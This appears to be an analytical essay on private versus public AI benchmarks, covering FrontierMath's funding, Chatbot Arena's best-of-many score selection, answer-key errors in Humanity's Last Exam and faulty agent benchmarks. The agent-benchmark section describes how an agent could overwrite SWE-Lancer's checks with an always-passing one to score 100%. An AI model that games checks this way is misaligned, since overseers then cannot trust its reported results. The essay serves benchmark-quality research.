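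GDPval gives the most detailed public account of how such a test is made. OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average. Candidates had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Each task went through at least three human reviews, and usually about five. Patwardhan and colleagues thank "vendor partners" for their help but don't name them or disclose what OpenAI paid them.

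They do give enough information for a rough estimate of the labour cost. At median wages for each occupation, the average task takes $391 worth of a professional's time, so doing all 1,320 once would cost about $517,000. Comparing a model's work with a person's takes an expert 109 minutes the first time they see a task, which costs $86 at the same wages. The published results used nine comparisons for each model on each of the 220 tasks, or 1,980 comparisons costing as much as $170,000 per model, although graders probably got faster as they learned the tasks. Experts this senior would normally charge more than the median wage.

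A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* used two job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath cost $400,000 to $2 million in total, assuming about 1,000 problems. The advertisements offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, $2,000 a month for full-time contributors, and $200,000 a year for a project leader. With the 300 problems that OpenAI commissioned, the same method gives roughly $200,000 to $1.1 million. Neither Epoch AI nor OpenAI has published the price.

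The experts also accept restrictions on how they work. FrontierMath's contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to email each other about the problems or write them up in online tools such as Overleaf and Colab. OpenAI edited the public GDPval tasks to remove details that might identify the people who wrote them. These measures protect the tests and, in OpenAI's case, the experts' privacy, but they make it harder for an expert who finds a fault to discuss it publicly.

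### When the examiner has clients

Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that Scale AI listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models. A company in this position has a financial reason to write tests that suit its clients. It could also favour them by accident if the training data it sells resembles its test questions, or if the same people write the training answers and later judge the models.

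Bansal and Maini tried to measure the last of these effects in a simulation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for the staff of two rival data companies, and each answered 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both copies then responded to 805 new requests, and GPT-4o and Claude judged which responses were better.

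GPT-4o narrowly preferred the copy trained on its own answers, by 407 to 396. Claude preferred its own copy by 489 to 314. On Chatbot Arena's rating scale, the GPT-4o copy was seven points ahead when GPT-4o was the judge and 81 behind when Claude was.

The choice of judge clearly mattered, but the experiment doesn't establish that both judges were biased. Bansal and Maini report a self-bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both percentages come from the same difference of 93 votes, divided by different totals. The Claude copy may have been better and GPT-4o misjudged it, or only Claude may have strongly favored its own style. Language models are also an imperfect substitute for human experts, who differ from one another more than repeated runs of one model do.

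Bansal and Maini say they don't see this effect in the actual SEAL rankings, so the conflict of interest is documented but any resulting bias is not. They recommend that evaluators declare their financial ties to the companies they rank and separate their testing and data businesses, as financial firms must do with divisions whose interests conflict. Publishing a list of clients would let readers check whether those clients do unusually well, without requiring Scale AI to reveal any questions.

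### Who paid for FrontierMath

Non-profits can have the same difficulty when a developer pays for their work. The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot of FrontierMath before OpenAI paid for the full benchmark. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark, but Epoch AI's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before saying so publicly. Epoch AI asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. That day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the answers. Epoch AI disclosed this in January 2025.

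The contract explains the public silence better than it explains what Epoch AI told the mathematicians. Epoch AI acknowledged that it had been free to tell them that an AI company was paying. It told only some of them, and did not name OpenAI. Forum commenters objected that some contributors had wanted to help the public watch for dangerous capabilities, and might not have taken part if they had known that a developer could use their problems to improve its models.

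The plan for a held-out set caused another argument. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, had said that the group would test o3 on new problems that OpenAI had never seen. Under the arrangement Epoch AI described in January, OpenAI would receive the text of 50 held-out problems but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argued that this broke Glazer's promise. Withholding the solutions makes it harder to train on the right answers, but a company with skilled mathematicians could work some of them out or practise on similar problems.

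Epoch AI later kept some problems entirely to itself. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the division in 2026:

| Part of FrontierMath | Private problems | OpenAI has the problems | OpenAI has the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

OpenAI's access has not given its models an obvious advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 whose solutions OpenAI had, and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 50% of the others. The hidden problems may be easier, so these comparisons can't rule out a small benefit, but a large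 benefit from memorized answers would be hard to reconcile with them.

### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to their work before they agree to take part. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* discloses OpenAI's funding and access. The organisation also publishes a list of its donors and clients.

Epoch AI's *Our funding* shows that OpenAI was still a client in 2026, when it is listed for an audit of FrontierMath's data. The company that owns most of the problems therefore also helped pay for a check on them. Epoch AI reported that the corrections that followed raised scores across the board and left the rankings similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first on the new version. These results would be surprising if OpenAI had used the audit to help its own models.

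The page gives the size of large donations but not the price of contracts, so readers can see that Epoch AI has also worked for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but not how much of its income comes from developers. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving is a large alternative source. It gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026 alone, many times any plausible cost of the original FrontierMath problems.

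Epoch AI funded its next mathematics benchmark differently, with a grant from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Its *FrontierMath* announcement for the Open Problems set describes 14 unsolved problems, all published in full. Nobody knew the answers, so there were none to leak. Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions, and promises to offer all buyers the same terms and give none exclusive rights. A buyer whose model solves a problem must tell Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed it. OpenAI is a client for this work too, but its competitors can buy the same access.

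This approach works only when a program can check a solution that no human has found, such as a polynomial that must have a certain property. Nobody could write such a program for a legal brief or a tax return, so benchmarks of professional work still need experts, and usually hidden questions.

### Why private tests multiply

Expert work is expensive, and publication can quickly reduce its value. A company that spends $500,000 on a test and then posts the answers lets its competitors use the test for free and exposes it to contamination. Epoch AI faces a similar cost with its Open Problems set, since it has to remove each problem once someone solves it and pay to find another.

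A hard task with a reliable grader is useful for training a model as well as for testing it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A data company can therefore sell similar tasks for either purpose, and a developer has a reason to keep its best tasks from rivals even if it never intends to train on them itself.

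An internal test is also valuable because a developer can use it as often as it likes. One commenter in the FrontierMath dispute argued that a single score for a finished model shows only how good that model is. A developer that holds the questions can compare dozens of small experimental models and keep the changes that help, so it can gain a lot from a benchmark without training on the answers. Glazer said that OpenAI used FrontierMath to evaluate o3 in-house, but there is no public evidence that it used the problems to choose between experimental designs.

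Companies have reasons to publish as well. A public benchmark can become the standard, and customers are more likely to believe a score that others can reproduce. OpenAI compromised by releasing a sixth of GDPval, which lets outsiders see what the tasks are like while the company keeps most of them private. For a data company, a leaderboard is probably also advertising, since it shows developers that the company can find experts who can stump their models.

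Outsiders can mostly only infer how much the developers hold beyond these examples. According to the public record, developers run internal tests, buy work from specialists and keep some of the results private. The largest companies have probably bought many more expert-written tasks than they have disclosed, because they have the money and the incentive. But no company has published an inventory, and outsiders can't tell whether the hidden tests separate the best models more clearly than the public ones do.

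An expensive test can still be flawed, as the errors in FrontierMath showed. A benchmark kept inside one company may contain just as many errors, and fewer people can find them.

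## Does keeping a test secret make its scores more reliable?

Secrecy makes a score more reliable if developers would otherwise have trained on the questions. It doesn't correct errors in the answer key, such as those in FrontierMath's, and it doesn't remove the effects of the harness or of chance variation in a small sample. It can also create a new problem, because a developer allowed to take a hidden test many times can publish its best result and withhold the others.

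### What a held-out set can catch

Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a public benchmark without having seen them, but it has memorised the answers to 20% of them. It gets the memorised questions right and solves 60% of the rest, so it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. This assumes that the memorised questions are as hard as the others. If they are easier, the model would have solved more of them anyway, and memorisation raises the score by less than eight points.

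Memorisation can inflate a score enough to reverse a ranking. A model that can solve 60% of a test's questions, and has memorised the answers to a fifth of both those it can solve and those it can't, scores 68%. A rival that can solve 65% and has memorised nothing scores 65%, so the better model ranks lower. If both have memorised the same fifth, they score 68% and 72%. The order is then correct, but the gap is four points instead of five.

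A test maker can look for the inflation by giving the model new, held-out questions of the same kind. With 100 of these questions, the standard error of a 60% score is about 4.9 points. The gap between the public and held-out scores would have to reach almost ten points to pass the usual 95% test, so the test maker would detect the inflation only about 37% of the time. With 400 questions, the standard error falls to about 2.4 points and the chance of detection rises to about 90%. These figures treat the public score as exact. If the public set also has only 400 questions, the chance of detection falls to about two in three.

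Ranking models takes more questions than detecting cheating of this size. A five-point gap between two models whose scores are not inflated by cheating is statistically significant at the 95% level only with about 720 held-out questions, unless the evaluator compares their answers question by question.

The held-out questions also have to be as hard as the public ones. The simplest way to ensure this is to write all the questions first and then split them at random. If the test maker wrote the two sets separately, it can run several models on both and look for one whose score drops much more than the others' on the held-out set.

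Problems released after a model's training data was collected can sometimes serve as a held-out set. Truong and colleagues cite a check of GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The model solved all ten of the older problems and none of the ten recent ones. If the two groups were equally hard for it, luck would produce this split about once in 185,000 tries.

### Open and closed models on 17 benchmarks

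Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally trail the best closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services. Across 17 benchmarks, Ihle (2026) found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests but 4 to 6 months on public ones.

For most of the benchmarks, Ihle's study sets score thresholds five percentage points apart and finds the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 reached several of the same thresholds in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The result is based on about 110 such comparisons. The lag has grown since early 2025 on both public and private tests, so the public ones are still useful for tracking the trend.

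We would expect this difference if the developers of open models had trained more heavily on public tests, either deliberately or because they did not filter the questions out of their data. But the two groups of benchmarks also test different kinds of work. The eight private ones include research mathematics, abstract puzzles, very long texts and METR's long tasks, while the nine public ones lean towards exams and ordinary coding. Open models may simply be worse at unfamiliar work. The newsletter Interconnects similarly observes that open models are very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, two of the private benchmarks, but unexpectedly strong on many others.

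A fairer check compares a public and a private test of the same subject. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) did this when it evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on the public SWE-bench Verified and its own unpublished PortBench. In PortBench, models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
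|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is five points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the public test, SWE-bench Verified, and 16 behind on the private one, PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, is six points behind on the first and 19 on the second, so DeepSeek's wider gap on the private test isn't clear evidence of contamination. PortBench may just be better at separating strong models from weaker ones, especially as many of the remaining tasks on SWE-bench Verified are faulty. Both of the weaker models may instead have seen the public tasks, and the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

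The choice of tests matters too. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, and about eight months behind on CAISI's own suite. CAISI had committed to its suite in advance, so it could not pick tests on which the model did badly. Secrecy can explain only part of the six-month difference, because only two of the suite's nine benchmarks were held out. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did poorly on a cybersecurity test that CAISI built from challenges on a university's training platform, and it beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests.

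DeepSeek claimed less for its model than its chosen benchmarks suggest. Its technical paper put the lag at about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, gives the lowest estimate for the same model, 2.2 months, using a combined index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

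For open models in general, the estimated lag can change by two or three months depending on the subject tested and the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. That is almost as much as the difference Ihle found between public and private tests. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* reports an average lag of four months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index between January and May 2026. It counts an open model as having caught up if it might plausibly be as good as the closed one, given the margins of error. The lag would be six months if the open model's best estimate had to be strictly higher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later estimates of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on furniture assembly.

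Secrecy can also widen the measured lag by accident. To keep their questions from developers, test makers often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store the data. A faulty setup at one of these companies lowers the open model's score, and private tests are more likely to be affected. CAISI avoided this problem when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro by running the model on cloud processors it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. Closed models may also have had an advantage on some private tests. For instance, OpenAI can see most of FrontierMath.

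I think training on public tests, or on very similar material, probably accounts for some of the difference, because the lag is larger on private tests in nearly every comparison. But "almost twice the lag" doesn't measure how much contamination there is. To measure that, someone would have to split one set of tasks at random, publish half, wait for new models, and see whether open models lost more ground on the hidden half.

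### What the theory of gaming supports

Truong and colleagues also use economic theory to argue for secrecy. They treat a benchmark as a game in which the test maker sets the rules and the developer decides how to spend its effort. If the developer knows exactly what will be rewarded, it can improve its score without improving the model. Two of the papers they rely on show that uncertainty can reduce this gaming, though neither is about secret questions.

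*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) models a jury that publishes a rule for accepting applicants, who can then pay to look better than they are. Suppose there is one applicant at each level of ability from 1 to 100, and those at 50 or above are qualified. Each extra point of apparent ability costs a third of what acceptance is worth.

If the jury sets the bar at 50, the applicants at 48 and 49 pay to reach it. If it raises the bar to 52, it accepts exactly the qualified applicants, but those at 50 and 51 now have to pay too. The first spends 2/3 of what an acceptance is worth and the second spends 1/3, so together they spend the value of one acceptance.

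A lottery can do better than a fixed bar. Suppose the jury accepts everyone at 51 or above, accepts the applicant at 50 two-thirds of the time and the applicant at 49 one-third of the time, and rejects everyone lower. An extra point then raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by at most one-third, which is worth no more than the resources needed to gain it, so nobody spends them. The jury makes two-thirds of a mistake on average, a smaller loss than the full unit that applicants wasted under the fixed bar.

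The jury in this example publishes the odds. Applicants know everything except how the draw will turn out, and Braverman and Garg reject secrecy as impractical because information leaks over time. Their result also depends on several assumptions:

- Each applicant has a single measurable feature.
- Paying to look better never makes an applicant more qualified.
- The jury can commit itself to the lottery. Once nobody is gaming the rule, the jury would do better to drop the lottery and set the bar at 50, and applicants who expect this will start paying again.

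Unlike these applicants, AI developers who train a model on difficult mathematics to raise its score often make it better at mathematics. Truong and colleagues compare the lottery to a hidden test whose questions keep changing, so that the same model may get a different score each time. The comparison is fair if the test maker draws a new sample from a large pool of questions each time, but a fixed hidden test involves no lottery because every entrant gets the same questions.

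The other paper, *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018), concerns a worker with two tasks. Only the worker knows which task is easier for them. If the employer announces how much each task counts, the worker puts too much effort into the easier one. The employer can instead announce two possible sets of weights and choose between them at random after the work is done.

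A simplified example shows why this helps. A developer can divide ten units of effort between coding and medicine, and each unit yields 10% more if spent on coding. The test maker will weight coding and medicine either 80/20 or 20/80. If the developer spends everything on coding, it scores 8.8 or 2.2, an average of 5.5. If it splits its effort evenly, it scores 5.4 or 5.1, an average of 5.25. A cautious developer would accept the slightly lower average to avoid the risk of scoring 2.2.

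A developer that cares only about its average score will still put all its effort into coding. Ederer and colleagues prove that some open scheme always beats the opaque one if the worker isn't cautious enough, if the worker has no private knowledge about which task is easier, or if the employer has little need for balanced work. The opaque scheme does best when the worker only slightly prefers one task. AI companies may not be cautious in this sense, since a company that wants to be first at something may prefer to gamble.

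Their argument supports hiding how much each subject will count, which a test maker could do even if the questions were published. It also resembles the reasoning behind ordinary exams, where students who can't predict the questions have to study the whole syllabus. But students usually know the syllabus, and developers likewise need to know what the test covers if it is meant to encourage broad improvement.

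Openness does better in other theoretical models from the same literature. Truong and colleagues describe work by Ghalme and others showing that a hidden rule can be less accurate than a public one if its maker doesn't know what people believe about it. Bechavod and others found that people who share information can work out parts of a hidden rule, which gives better-connected groups an advantage. In AI testing, the companies that submit the most models are in the best position to work out parts of a hidden test.

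### What secrecy leaves unprotected

A secret test still saturates as models improve. A model that can really solve 97% of the questions will score about 97% whether or not they are public. FrontierMath is close to its ceiling even though almost all of it is private, and the few private tests in Akhtar and colleagues' sample were about as saturated as the public ones. Fixing saturation requires harder questions, because secrecy only ensures that scores reflect real ability until models reach the ceiling.

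Running a hidden test can also expose it. To test a closed model, the evaluator normally has to send every question through the developer's interface, where the developer could log them all. The logs wouldn't include the answer key, but a company with enough experts could write its own answers. Truong and colleagues consider this a greater danger than leaks from human exams, because people forget most of what they read during an exam.

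Contracts can forbid developers from keeping the questions, and secure computation may eventually make them technically difficult to copy. Scale AI takes the cruder precaution of excluding models from SEAL after possible exposure to the questions. The ARC Prize Foundation calls one part of its puzzle benchmark "semi-private" because a limited number of outside companies may have seen the tasks.

Open-weight models are easier to test in secret because evaluators can run them on their own machines, as CAISI did. Hidden tests are therefore least secure when used on closed models, which usually perform better.

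Scores also leak information about a test, because a developer that submits one version after another learns which changes raise its score, even if it never sees a question. Kaggle uses a separate hidden set for its final ranking for this reason. Chatbot Arena provides the best evidence of how repeated submissions affect a ranking of frontier models.

### Picking the best score on Chatbot Arena

Users of Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, vote between two unnamed models, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against the lower-rated one, and a model with a 17-point lead should win about 52%. Users keep supplying new requests, so a developer can't memorise the test in advance.

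*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a few large companies were testing many unnamed versions of their models on the site before release. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4 and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images, while Google tested ten. The study found no such tests by academic groups.

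Their main objection is that a company can submit many versions and keep only the highest rating. Each rating is a little too high or too low by chance, so if the versions are equally good, the highest rating will usually be too high. With 27 such versions and a standard error of ten points, it would be about 20 points too high on average.

To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One got a rating of 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which got 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

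LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the ratings gave no evidence of a difference. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection. A company that can discard the lower rating can publish the higher one even when the difference is only noise, and most readers look at the rank.

LMArena's estimate of the effect is more persuasive than that of Singh and colleagues. LMArena calculated that a company testing 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. A rough calculation for 50 equally good versions gives about 14 points, so LMArena's figure is plausible. Singh and colleagues used a simulation to argue for larger gains, but their paper gives about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20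 in another. LMArena objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, an amount they had chosen arbitrarily.

The two sides disagree more deeply about versions that really differ. LMArena says a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. If voters really prefer the winning version, new votes will confirm its lead. But those votes come from the same kind of voter, so they can't show whether the company chose a better model or just one that suits the site's users.

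The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on the LMArena leaderboard was not the one that people could download. LMArena's operators said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clear that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and changed their rules.

Singh and colleagues also argued that large companies got more of the site's data. They estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of it and Google's 19.2%. When they trained a model on a mix with 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

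Part of the dispute over data is about which models count as open. LMArena put the share for open models at 40.9% and criticized the paper for reporting 8.8%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and a further 29.7% for models with open weights, for a total of 38.6%.

Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. The operators benefit from keeping the large companies as customers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that the site's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* shows that the site had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models by the time it had evaluated about 400 public ones.

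The operators first responded to the paper by saying that they published only the score of the model a company released. Willison, a software developer who follows the field, was disappointed because their response ignored how the company had chosen that model. Arena has since adopted some safeguards. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, marks a score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. A company that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

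These rules deal with lucky ratings and swapped models. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions, withdraw them and receive the results privately. Arena also gives companies conversation data from the tests to help improve their models. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of versions, perhaps to three at a time. Publishing just the number of versions beside each rating would be a smaller change that would let readers judge how much selection had taken place.

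### Secret questions with a public design

Truong and colleagues compare five existing tests to see how their proposal for secret content and a public design might work.

| Test | Who sees the questions | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Test-takers, under supervision | Specifications and links to university grades | Human exams leak less than AI tests |
| NIST face recognition | NIST | Methods, error rates and demographic differences | Few details of the tasks |
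| SEAL | Scale AI and its experts | General method and scores | Scale AI sells data to developers |
| HELM | Everyone, with a few exceptions | Nearly everything | Developers can train on it |
| Chatbot Arena | Users and, in part, the developers | Ranking code and a sample of the data | Selection among private versions |

The SAT and the NIST tests come closest to the proposal. Studies have compared SAT scores with university grades, including for different groups of students, but most AI benchmarks have nothing comparable. A test of legal reasoning, for example, would need evidence that models with higher scores also make fewer mistakes in real legal work, and collecting it would be slow and expensive.

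Companies send their face recognition software to NIST, which can then run every product on the same images without showing those images to the companies. NIST often keeps the images secret after the test too. It publishes detailed reports, including differences in error rates by race, age and sex. Developers of closed frontier models don't normally hand over their models, so an AI evaluator can report its results in as much detail as NIST much more easily than it can keep its test secret from the developers.

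HELM, a set of tests from Stanford that grades models on seven measures, such as accuracy and fairness, is mostly public. It publishes its prompts, the models' answers and the scoring programs for 42 kinds of task, so anyone can check for mistakes or repeat a result. It keeps some medical questions private to protect patients. Supporters of full openness would deal with contamination by constantly adding new questions, which works as long as someone can afford to write them.

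The comparison overstates how open and how private Chatbot Arena is. Truong and colleagues say that the site releases all its prompts, answers and votes, but its policy promises to release only a fraction of the data. They also rate its content as fairly private, although Arena shares conversations with the developers whose unreleased models it tests.

Their proposal is also inconsistent about scoring. They count the scoring rule as content, which they say should be secret, and criticise Chatbot Arena for using a formula that companies can exploit. Elsewhere they say a public design should disclose the scoring methods. I think the scoring method should be public. Because outsiders knew the formula, they could work out how choosing the best of several versions would distort the ratings. A secret formula would have made this distortion harder to prove but would not have prevented it.

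Splitting a benchmark into content and design also leaves out how many times each company may take the test. On Chatbot Arena, the questions were always new and the scoring formula was public, but a company could still choose which of 27 private results to publish. A benchmark with secret questions therefore needs a published limit on attempts, or at least a published count.

With those additions, I think the proposal is a sensible default for tests that have a fixed answer key and are expensive to write. The test maker would have to keep replacing questions as they leak or become too easy. It could publish retired questions and their answers so that outsiders could check the key, though too late to correct scores that buyers and regulators had already used. Even a late check would be useful for a benchmark with as many errors as FrontierMath had.

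## What is lost when informative evaluations stay private?

The best-documented loss is that outsiders cannot check the tests for errors. Researchers have repeatedly found wrong answers and faulty scoring in open benchmarks, and they needed access to the tasks to find them. Secrecy also makes it harder to judge a restricted model, hold a developer to its own standards and follow progress over time, and it prevents some people from running the tests at all. Test makers have good reasons to withhold some material, but those reasons rarely justify everything they withhold.

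### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam by inviting experts to write questions that leading models could not answer. Nearly 1,000 contributors competed for a $500,000 prize pool. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models, and human reviewers chose 2,500 of these for the public exam. The organisers also keep a private set to detect models that have trained on the public one.

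The filter lets through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked as having failed. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and that no model's answer ever matched it. Those 3,500 questions would make up 27% of the 13,000 that passed. Human reviewers then had to catch them, but *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

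In 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit research lab, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed work directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. A contradicted answer isn't always wrong, because published papers contain mistakes too. FutureHouse also had an interest in showing that its own agent worked.

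The organisers replied with audits of 200 questions. Phan and colleagues put expert disagreement with the answers at 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure was 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to make a question disputed. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how an error is defined. About a month after the exam's launch, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results* had already announced rewards for reports of major errors. The organisers later set up HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep updating.

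The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came from a developer, Alibaba, and its Qwen model team, and covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several leading models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. One question asked how often a model should accept words proposed by an identical copy of itself. In theory it always should, but the answer key gave a lower rate because different software routines on a graphics chip can produce slightly different numbers.

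Zhai and colleagues changed a question or answer in about 26% of the text-only exam, judging by the models' scores. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points on the whole text-only exam and 29.9 points on the changed part, which implies that share if its scores on the remaining questions stayed the same. Most of the other models' scores imply nearly the same share. The 1,143 revisions don't mean that 46% of the answers were wrong, because some affected only the written explanation, which doesn't count towards a model's score.

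| Model | Original exam | Revised exam |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

The revision left the models in the same order, except that it broke a tie for fourth place. Alibaba's own model was in that tie and came out just behind, so the revision does not seem to have favoured it. But some of the gaps between models changed a good deal. Claude Opus 4.5's lead over DeepSeek V3.2, for example, fell from five points on the original exam to just over two on the revised one. The gains may be slightly too large, because Zhai and colleagues used models to help check the revised answers, which could have shifted some of those answers towards what models tend to say.

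Errors were still turning up in the exam in September 2026. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, reviewed 99 of the exam's questions to find sound ones to use. Sixteen had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible. The researchers reported these errors to the organisers, but had found them only because they wanted to use the questions in their own study.

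Outsiders cannot check the exam's private questions in this way. These went through the same filter as the public ones, so they probably have a similar share of errors unless the organisers have cleaned them separately.

The holder of a private test can also correct it, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. That correction came about 19 months after Epoch AI announced the benchmark, while FutureHouse published its audit of Humanity's Last Exam about six months after the exam appeared. Two cases are too few to show that public tests are generally corrected faster. The larger difference is that the FrontierMath review depended on Epoch AI deciding to do it and finding the money, while anyone could examine Humanity's Last Exam without asking its makers.

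### Faulty scoring in tests of agents

Benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, can go wrong in more ways than a written exam. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote a checklist and applied it to ten popular ones. Its two main criteria are that an agent can complete the task only if it has the ability being tested, and that a passing score means the agent completed the task. Seven benchmarks failed on the first criterion, seven failed on the second, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

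Zhu and colleagues then ran experiments to measure the damage:

- **τ-bench**, a customer-service test, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.
- **SWE-Lancer**, a programming test, kept its checks in a password-protected file that an agent could overwrite without the password. An agent could replace them with a check that always passes and score 100%.
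- **KernelBench**, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points because it varied the numbers in the test data but not their arrangement.
- **OSWorld** relied on live websites that had since changed. This broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on them by 28 points.

Errors of this size could easily reverse a ranking. The errors in τ-bench and SWE-Lancer would also reward an agent for being lazy or dishonest.

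The checklist also led to repairs. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in websites. One type of attack makes a database pause, and the benchmark counted the attack as a success if the pause command appeared in the database's log, even if the command had not run. Correcting this and a second fault removed 33 points of overestimation. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a later benchmark of AI research agents, follows the same checklist. It keeps the agent away from the held-out data, uses a separate program to calculate the scores, and publishes the code, data and harness. It also discloses the main item it is missing, a comparison with human researchers.

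Zhu and colleagues chose only open-source benchmarks because those were the ones they could inspect, so their findings don't show that open benchmarks are worse than private ones. A company's internal agent tests can have the same technical problems, such as files that an agent can overwrite. The company can use the public checklist to look for them, but readers of its system card can't tell whether it did.

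### Judging a restricted model

When a developer restricts the model as well as the tests, outsiders have to judge it from second-hand evidence. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company considered the model's hacking ability so dangerous that it withheld general access and started Project Glasswing, a programme costing more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes one who objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves, and that Anthropic had not made clear what part people had played in finding the software flaws.

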